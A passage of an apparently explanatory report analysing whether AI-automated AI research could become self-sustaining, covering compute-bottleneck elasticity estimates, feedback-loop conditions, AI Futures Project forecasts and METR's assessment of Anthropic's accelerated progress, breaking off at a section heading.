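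Whitfill and Wu see merit in each version. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate.

The one-third ratio is a particular problem for the frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments is the same for every lab in every year. The equation can then only test whether labs with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. They did not employ fewer, but a lab racing to grow might keep hiring for reasons unrelated to σ. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply about nine units of experimental compute for every unit of final training, 27 times the assumed ratio. The error would be harmless if it were the same every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

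Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data, with the following results. The standard errors in brackets allow for data errors.

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

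They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row is an exception, because changing how they calculated compute prices moved the baseline estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. Even at a σ of 0.89, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's research effort. Two standard errors above the frontier version's main estimate, σ is about 0.7 and the ceiling is 5.7 times today's effort.

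Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from *GATE* and lets it range from 0 to 0.83. In his simulations, uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would keep accelerating. But his σ is for substitution between research tasks, and his model leaves out experimental compute, so this result doesn't show that experiments hardly matter.

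### The case for an early limit

Because there is so little direct evidence, both sides of the debate rely on comparisons and on arguments about how AI research works. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a shortage of experiments would limit progress early. It takes a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and predicts from it that any acceleration driven by software alone will die out before efficiency improves tenfold.

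Epoch AI also points out that, of the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch AI accepts that the comparison doesn't show how far researchers could replace them. Its other evidence is that programming libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research but brought only marginal benefits, as would be expected if other parts of the work held researchers back.

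That last observation does little to distinguish between the possible values of σ. In the table of CES results, ten times more labour raises research effort 2.4-fold if σ is 0.71 and 3.2-fold if it is 1. Earlier tools probably saved far less labour than that, so the difference would have been even smaller. OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 is more direct evidence on whether agents replace experiments, although the company's compute had also grown.

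Time could be a constraint even for a lab with plenty of chips. Ho and Whitfill note that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If an idea needs four tests in sequence and each takes a week, a million agents will still have to wait four weeks. The standard equations leave out these delays, so they predict almost instant progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

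### The case for a late one

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably wouldn't limit progress until late in an acceleration. He first argues that economic estimates of ρ are weak evidence. They range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere between 2 and 100. The studies behind them often observe only a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while research agents could multiply labour by many orders of magnitude.

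Studies over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. One explanation is that a factory that suddenly gains many workers can't use them well until it reorganises production around them. Davidson expects that fast-thinking agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, whereas a factory might need years.

Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. Their median guess was a sixfold speedup. That exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling for unlimited labour when σ is about 0.7, so either the guess is too high or that value of σ is too low. Eight guesses aren't strong evidence, but they show how restrictive the manufacturing estimate of σ would be.

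Davidson's own reasoning about the ceiling is similar. Abundant agents could generate better ideas, design more informative tests, stop failing runs early and tune every part of the software. He finds it implausible that these improvements would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he has some doubt about any ceiling below 30. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on his intuition about the ceiling, so it has little force for somebody who doesn't share that intuition, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

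Choosing better experiments has a limited benefit. Eliminating all the wasted chip time in the *ComputeWise* tests would have let agents run about 1.9 times as many useful experiments. Making experiments smaller could help more, because testing each idea with a thousandth of the compute lets a lab run a thousand times as many tests.

Davidson's most important argument about experiments is that they need less compute as algorithmic efficiency (A) rises. If A doubles, a lab can train twice as many test models of the same capability on the same chips. If the compute needed to run each agent also halves, E and W in the CES function both double. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because the ceiling on research effort has risen.

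Better methods let a lab run more experiments only if models of a fixed capability remain worth testing. If a useful experiment instead has to use 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a lab whose largest run takes 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁴ FLOP for each test. Better methods then make the test models more capable but don't let the lab run more of them.

Forethought replies that labs may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. It also notes that over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This history is weaker evidence that progress can continue with fewer such experiments if efficiency gains depend on scale. The same growth in training runs increased the measured advantage of transformers over LSTMs, which could have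 hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

### Ideas that work only at large scale

The minimum size of a useful experiment depends on what labs are looking for. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that most important innovations take compute to discover and are useless at small scales. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly reports from research at the University of Chicago that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. If so, agents restricted to small experiments would mostly find minor improvements.

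The record is more mixed than Erdil suggests. Transformers already had a large and growing advantage over LSTMs in the small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, so a lab could have spotted it with almost no compute by today's standards. But a lab that tested only small models would have seen little benefit from the Chinchilla correction, and when filtering data it could have picked the wrong dataset for its larger models.

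Labs can reduce this risk by testing a method at several sizes and extrapolating the trend. Agents could run many such series and analyse them carefully, but the final check still needs a large run. Small tests seem good enough to find some of the most valuable ideas, but not to choose reliably among them. Davidson also stresses that AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better software around an existing model. A lab could shift its agents toward whichever route needed the least experimental compute, so a compute shortage would have to affect every route to stop progress.

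The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven explosion despite any shortage of compute, which it defines as effective compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. If A normally triples each year, a tenfold acceleration sustained for a full year would add 4.8 orders of magnitude, so the two events are similar. Erdil says his own arguments aren't very strong, and Davidson isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the outcome.

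Their disagreement matters more for the later stages. If labour grows tenfold, research effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level when σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times when σ is 1. If labour grows 1,000-fold, it rises to 10 times and 32 times respectively. Davidson regards differences up to about this point as modest, but a threefold difference in research effort would be large for a forecast of the next year.

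### Trials that could settle the matter

A lab could measure σ by randomly assigning agents and experimental compute to its research teams, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The increases would have to be large, because even doubling the researchers has a similar effect at different values of σ. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is about 0.7. A trial would need a huge number of teams to detect that difference. No manager could estimate the effect that accurately either, so the survey they propose would need to ask about a more extreme change.

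A lab can multiply agents far more easily than people, which makes an extreme trial possible. Suppose it gives half of its trial teams 100 times more agent labour and, independently, gives half of the teams ten times more experimental compute. The CES function with equal weights predicts the following gains in research effort from the extra agents.

| σ | Gain with ordinary experimental compute | Gain with 10 times as much |
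|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 35 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 10 times |
| 0 | None | 10 times |

If the extra agents help both kinds of team equally, σ is 1. If they help much more where experiments are plentiful, σ is below 1 and there is a ceiling. This comparison works without knowing how much real thinking each agent does, and even if doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery. For almost no money, a survey could also ask managers how much 100 times more agents would help with their present chips, and how much they would help with ten times as many chips for experiments.

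A lab could afford the agents for the trial. At OpenAI's list prices, 100 times the median researcher's use in August comes to $60,000 a day per researcher. Supplying a team of ten for 60 working days would cost $36 million, or about a thousandth of a yearly compute bill like Anthropic's. The extra experiments would add to the cost. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from one another during the trial, which a lab racing its competitors might resist. They would need enough time to reorganise their work around the agents, so a trial of only a few weeks could underestimate σ, as short-run studies of factories do.

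The lab would also have to judge the teams by how well their methods work in larger models, or it would reward ideas that help only small ones. Ho and Whitfill propose separate scaling experiments to test this, along with randomly assigned compute budgets for researchers. A lab could take the methods that did best in small runs, test them again with 10, 100 and 1,000 times more compute, and count how many stayed ahead. If most did, agents could rely on small experiments and the baseline version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be more accurate, but if the rankings kept changing, the frontier version would be more accurate. Testing methods at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run the whole series.

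## When AI-driven research would keep accelerating by itself

Adding agents speeds up a lab's research once. Progress keeps accelerating only if the better methods the agents find improve the agents themselves enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips.

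Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a lab staffed entirely by machines will still slow down.

### Deriving the condition

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) is R^λ × A^(−β). Suppose that better methods raise A by 1%. Further improvements are then harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. But the lab's next model is also more capable, so its agents do more useful work and research effort (R) rises. Let k be the number of ECI points a model gains when A rises by one unit of the natural logarithm (about 2.7-fold), and let u be the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point. The 1% rise in A raises research effort by u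 × k %, and the growth rate of A by λ × u × k %. Growth speeds up if this gain exceeds the loss:

λ × u × k > β

Dividing by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

(λ / β) × u × k > 1

Here λ / β is the return to research, and the whole product is the strength of the feedback loop. If the strength is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. In that case, a lab whose efficiency starts out tripling every year would in theory reach infinite efficiency in about four and a half years. If the strength is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before, so A keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

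The infinite result comes from assuming that the three factors never change. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, so the condition describes the loop only at a given moment.

### What an extra ECI point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, as before, and k at 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute (T). Using that slope for A assumes that better methods and more compute improve a model in the same way. The condition becomes

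u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so one extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and the switch between them would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Tripling A over a year adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and labs have had to triple their research effort to achieve it. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, those 7 points would have to triple research effort by themselves, so each point would have to raise it by about 17%, compounded (about 15% in logarithms).

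To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude multiplied their output by four. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

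u = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or 9% per point when compounded. The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also comes from the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points don't quite match.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how much of the growth in capability comes from better methods. GPT-5 scored 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier, so the best models were gaining about 17 points a year. The calibration attributes 7 of those points to better methods. If A grew tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, while training compute grew fourfold, methods would account for between 10 and 11 of the 17. The threshold would then fall to about a 10% increase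 in research effort per point, which is close to the survey figure.

The 9% is also an average, so u may have been rising across the 16 points. If AI had given the engineers no help for the first eight points, the fourfold gain would have come entirely from the last eight, at 17% per point in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

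Later self-reports are ambiguous. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now speed up their work about 12-fold, three times the figure from April. A lab gaining 17 points a year would have gained about 10 since April, which puts u at 11%. If Anthropic's models gained points twice as fast, u would be less than 6%.

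METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that doesn't depend on self-reports. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. That would exceed 15% per ECI point if Fable 5 were less than four points ahead. But speeding up a script suits agents unusually well, because they can check each attempt by timing it. To estimate u, a lab would need to run the same test on several kinds of research.

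### Checking the estimate against spending

Spending provides a second estimate of u. If a lab minimises its costs, u equals γ, the exponent that converts a model's quality into a quantity of agents, multiplied by the agents' share of research spending. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a minimum share for agents, although the paper doesn't calculate it:

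share > 0.154 / γ

The minimum is 51% if γ is 0.3. If γ is 0.15, it is slightly over 100%, which is impossible.

The ECI makes no difference to this result, because γ is x / 6.5 and multiplying by k cancels the division. Here x, between 1 and 2, is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that can replace one of training compute. The condition is then

return to research × x × agents' share > 1

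Agents probably account for much less than half of research spending. If their share is 7%, u is 1% to 2%, and the loop has about 0.1 of the required strength, compared with 0.56 from the survey.

Much of the disagreement arises because the survey measured the output of people, who are only one input to research. With the elasticity of 0.40 for people from the example of North and South, quadrupling their output raises research effort 1.7-fold, or about 3.5% per point over 16 points. The spending method gives 2% to 4.5% per point if agents have a 15% share, so the two estimates can agree fairly well, at roughly a quarter of the required strength.

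Both could still be too low, since labs may be running too few agents and γ may undervalue better models. Self-reports are probably too high.

### Agents that make agents cheaper

In the account so far, better methods help the agents only by making their model more capable, but more efficient inference also lets a lab run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second stock of ideas with its own feedback loop. More agents find further efficiency gains, which let the lab run still more agents. The added agents also speed up work on training methods.

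Suppose that inference efficiency responds to research effort as strongly as A does, which is plausible given that the two seem to have improved at similar rates. When both double, the better model is worth x doublings of the number of agents, and cheaper inference adds one more. The condition becomes

return to research × (x + 1) × agents' share > 1

| Return to research | x | Share needed without cheaper inference | Share needed with it |
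|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 2.1 | 1 | 48% | 24% |
| 2.1 | 2 | 24% | 16% |

These shares are also derived from the paper's figures. They would be lower still if better methods made experiments cheaper, as Davidson argues.

The loop gets stronger as agents take over people's work, because agents' share of spending rises. If agents replaced all the people in the North and South example and took over their share, agents would account for 55% of spending, enough to satisfy the condition in every row of the last column.

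Automation would also cause a large one-off speedup even if the loop stayed too weak to sustain acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, which would raise research effort about 42-fold at an elasticity of 0.55. The speedup would fade if the loop's strength were below 1, and a shortage of experiments could make it much smaller from the start.

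One experiment suggests that the inference loop is currently weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's tests of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If extra agent time soon stops producing ideas, making that time cheaper achieves little. This result came from a single run on a small model that people had already optimised heavily, so it may understate what agents could do with a lab's less polished code.

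### Revenue and chips

In practice, the supply of chips isn't fixed. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more training, experiments and agents. This economic loop can accelerate progress even if no one finds a better method. Leaving out data, and assuming that each 1% of extra revenue adds 1% to purchases of chips, it would sustain itself if

(rise in revenue per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

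so the threshold is again about 15% per point.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. Capability rises 17 points a year, so the natural logarithm of revenue grew by about 0.08 per point, which gives this loop a strength of 0.54. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the loops can be added together. Adding the survey's 0.56 gives 1.1, just past the threshold, before counting revenue that pays for experiments and agents.

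That sum is probably too high, because it treats all revenue growth as a result of better models, when some came from customers discovering existing products. It also uses the survey figure that ignores the other inputs to research. Labs get much of their money from investors, whose expectations can rise or fall faster than any index of capability. The economic loop is also slower, because companies have to build data centres and connect them to power. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

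Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the economic loop to the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, AI also does research on computer hardware, and companies reinvest the extra output in more chips. Growth becomes explosive once AI can perform 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to this outcome as automating one in producing final goods, because the returns to hardware research have historically been high.

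The 13% is low because the model assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important, and they show that AI would have to keep automating new tasks quickly to overcome them. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

### Why a spurt could end

A lab could pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One cause is that agents improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of ten reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating it entirely would reduce the total by only 50%, so the other process soon limits progress. Some processes also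 have a limit on how much they can improve. If software already keeps chips busy half of the time, agents can at most double that.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the remaining improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, but agents can reach only the share h that hangs low. If H and G stand for the efforts of humans and agents, each multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, then

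apples remaining = h × e^(−H − G) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

If h is 0.3, agents can pick at most 30% of the apples that people have left unpicked, however much effort they put in. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before. Each new model therefore causes a jump in efficiency, whereas in the Jones equation more agents raise the growth rate. If new models are released often, the jumps could look like steady progress.

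Their examples come from early 2026. Karpathy had an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two AI contributions gained roughly 1% each by making existing code run faster, whereas a new optimiser from human researchers had cut training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem, but that running a second agent wouldn't double this. Models have improved considerably since, so h is probably higher now.

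Research can also keep accelerating by itself in the apple-picking model. Each generation of agents picks every apple within reach, and the resulting efficiency gains let the next generation reach higher. The acceleration sustains itself if raising the agents' reach by one step exposes enough new apples to raise it by more than one further step. Progress could therefore speed up in a part of the tree with many apples and stall where they are sparse.

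Scale-dependent innovations could also weaken the loop, because their gains grow only if training compute does. In an invented example from Davidson, a lab trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the lab had kept to its 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have cut it by a factor of only 2.5. Using the smaller gain lowers the return to research by about a quarter, which would raise the threshold from 15% to about 20% per point. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller, because training compute grows little between measurements if a lab measures efficiency every few months.

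Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute, so capability eventually stalls if compute stays flat. They also doubt this case because labs may have found methods that work best at large scales as a result of planning larger runs. With a fixed supply of chips, labs could direct their agents towards methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

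The abilities that improve might also be too narrow to be useful in other fields. Agents can quickly check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research programme is wise or a legal strategy is sound. Progress could therefore accelerate in mathematics and in optimising algorithms while other abilities improved at the old pace. Algorithmic efficiency would rise rapidly when measured on tests of the accelerating skills, but revenue might not, and the economic loop would then be little stronger.

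A sudden speedup in AI progress doesn't necessarily mean that AI-driven research is accelerating itself. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, but that the pace then stayed roughly constant. Self-sustaining acceleration would have kept raising the pace.

### The AI Futures Project's model and forecasts

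The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, simulates how the loop changes over time. In its model, rising effective compute lets AI automate coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

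The forecast depends on how much effective compute that milestone requires. The group originally estimated this from METR's time horizons. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help. They then estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and extend the trend to the level expected of an Automated Coder.

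According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring. The group's forecasts changed little in August, but moved sharply earlier on 10 November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's findings that AI progress at Anthropic was running at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

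All of the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
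|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift to researchers' labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods extend a trend and leave out automation's effect on the pace of research. The forecasts for 2027 therefore don't depend on the loop's strength exceeding 1, and they could be right even if progress slowed afterwards. Extending the uplift per point means assuming that u keeps rising, which is the pattern Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

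The February date is the least reliable. It comes from simulations that the model had given a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The model also summarises software progress in a single number, so Cunningham and Shetty doubt that it could reproduce a jump followed by a stall.

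*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines each link in the loop and draws a more cautious conclusion from the same evidence. Davidson now thinks a higher ECI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He has changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour raises total research effort, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He also thinks research effort improves models somewhat more than he had assumed. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

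The new forecasts and Davidson's revisions depend heavily on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic. If other changes at the company caused more of it than METR thinks, u would be lower and the forecasts for 2027 would have much less support.

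## How much of Anthropic's faster progress is due to AI

METR formed that judgement while working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives these dates and reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also had access to Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

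Readers can check little of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

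### Measuring the acceleration

METR's main public evidence of faster progress is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Alternative choices gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Bot Mutiny reports that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

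Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early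 warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. These estimates all rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

A doubling doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, even though coding agents contributed little to research when reasoning models arrived that year. METR's baseline period begins a month before that acceleration, so the new one seems to be in addition to it.

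### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (T) didn't cause the acceleration. If T grows at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithmic efficiency (A). In the worked example where effective compute grew 12-fold a year, doubling the pace means 144-fold growth a year. With T still growing fourfold, A would have to grow 36-fold a year instead of threefold, so its logarithm would grow 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

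METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share means that AI raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace and other factors added the rest.

Little public evidence supports the 80% figure. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, which leaves only the exclusion of training compute and some remarks from staff. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. The 80% figure therefore refers mainly to AI that helps people do research.

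### Credit for the extra experiments

Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out experimental compute (E). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that those chips deserve part of the credit. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

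speed of algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

This is the research-effort index from the North and South example, with people and agents merged into one input. Suppose AI makes researchers k times as productive. With experimental compute fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of k^0.55. Each chip also becomes k^0.55 times as useful, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If the price of chips and the value of a given amount of progress haven't changed, the lab should keep adding chips until the last one added is only as useful as the last one was before the productivity gain.

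Let m be the factor by which experimental compute rises. An extra 1% of compute always raises progress by 0.45%, so the usefulness of one more chip is proportional to progress divided by compute. It returns to its old level when both have risen by the same factor:

k^0.55 × m^0.45 = m

Dividing both sides by m^0.45 gives k^0.55 = m^0.55, and therefore m = k. The lab should increase its experimental compute exactly as much as AI has increased its researchers' productivity. Progress then speeds up by

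k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this and compute 45%. For example, if k is 2, more productive researchers speed up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling the experimental compute multiplies that by 1.37.

Tadepalli applies these shares to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, which attributes 44% (0.55 × 80%) to AI and 36% to experimental compute. The other 20% remains unexplained, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. If overall progress is now twice as fast, AI's direct contribution alone would have made it only about 1.4 times as fast.

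The objection also lowers the estimate of how much AI must be raising researchers' productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must then become 2.5 times as fast (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2). Researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive to achieve this if experimental compute followed its previous trend, but only 2.5 times as productive if compute rose in step with their productivity.

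Cotra gets a higher figure by assuming that labour and compute matter equally and that compute grows no faster than before. Doubling or tripling the speed of algorithmic progress then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she guesses that it may now be about 10-fold. Anthropic staff informally report a similar uplift, 12-fold. But if they were right and experimental compute had risen just as much, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress about eight times as fast as before, before allowing for harder ideas. Either the staff overestimate their uplift or Anthropic has added much less compute than Tadepalli argues it should.

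### What the extra compute cost

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that a lab can buy any number of chips at the same price. In reality, a lab may have to pay more for chips at short notice or take them from final training and customers, starting with the least valuable uses. Suppose that each doubling of experimental compute multiplies the cost of one more chip by 2^θ. The lab then stops adding chips earlier, and labour's share of the combined effect rises to

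(0.55 + θ) / (1 + θ)

If θ is 0, the share is 55%, as before. If the cost doubles with every doubling of compute, θ is 1 and the share is 78%.

METR's estimate could be right if the 20% it doesn't credit to AI consists of extra experimental compute. Labour would then have to account for 80% of the combined effect. This requires a θ of 1.25, which means the cost of another chip rises about 2.4-fold with each doubling. Barlark gives Tadepalli's own threshold as roughly 2.5.

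Labour's share would be lower if ideas and experiments were complements, because a lab with many more ideas would pay high prices to test them. According to Barlark, the share would then stay under 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling. Some of METR's interviews support this. One researcher said that ideas and compute now held back the work and code no longer did. Another said that people could try ten ideas at once and see what worked.

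### How fast the chips could move

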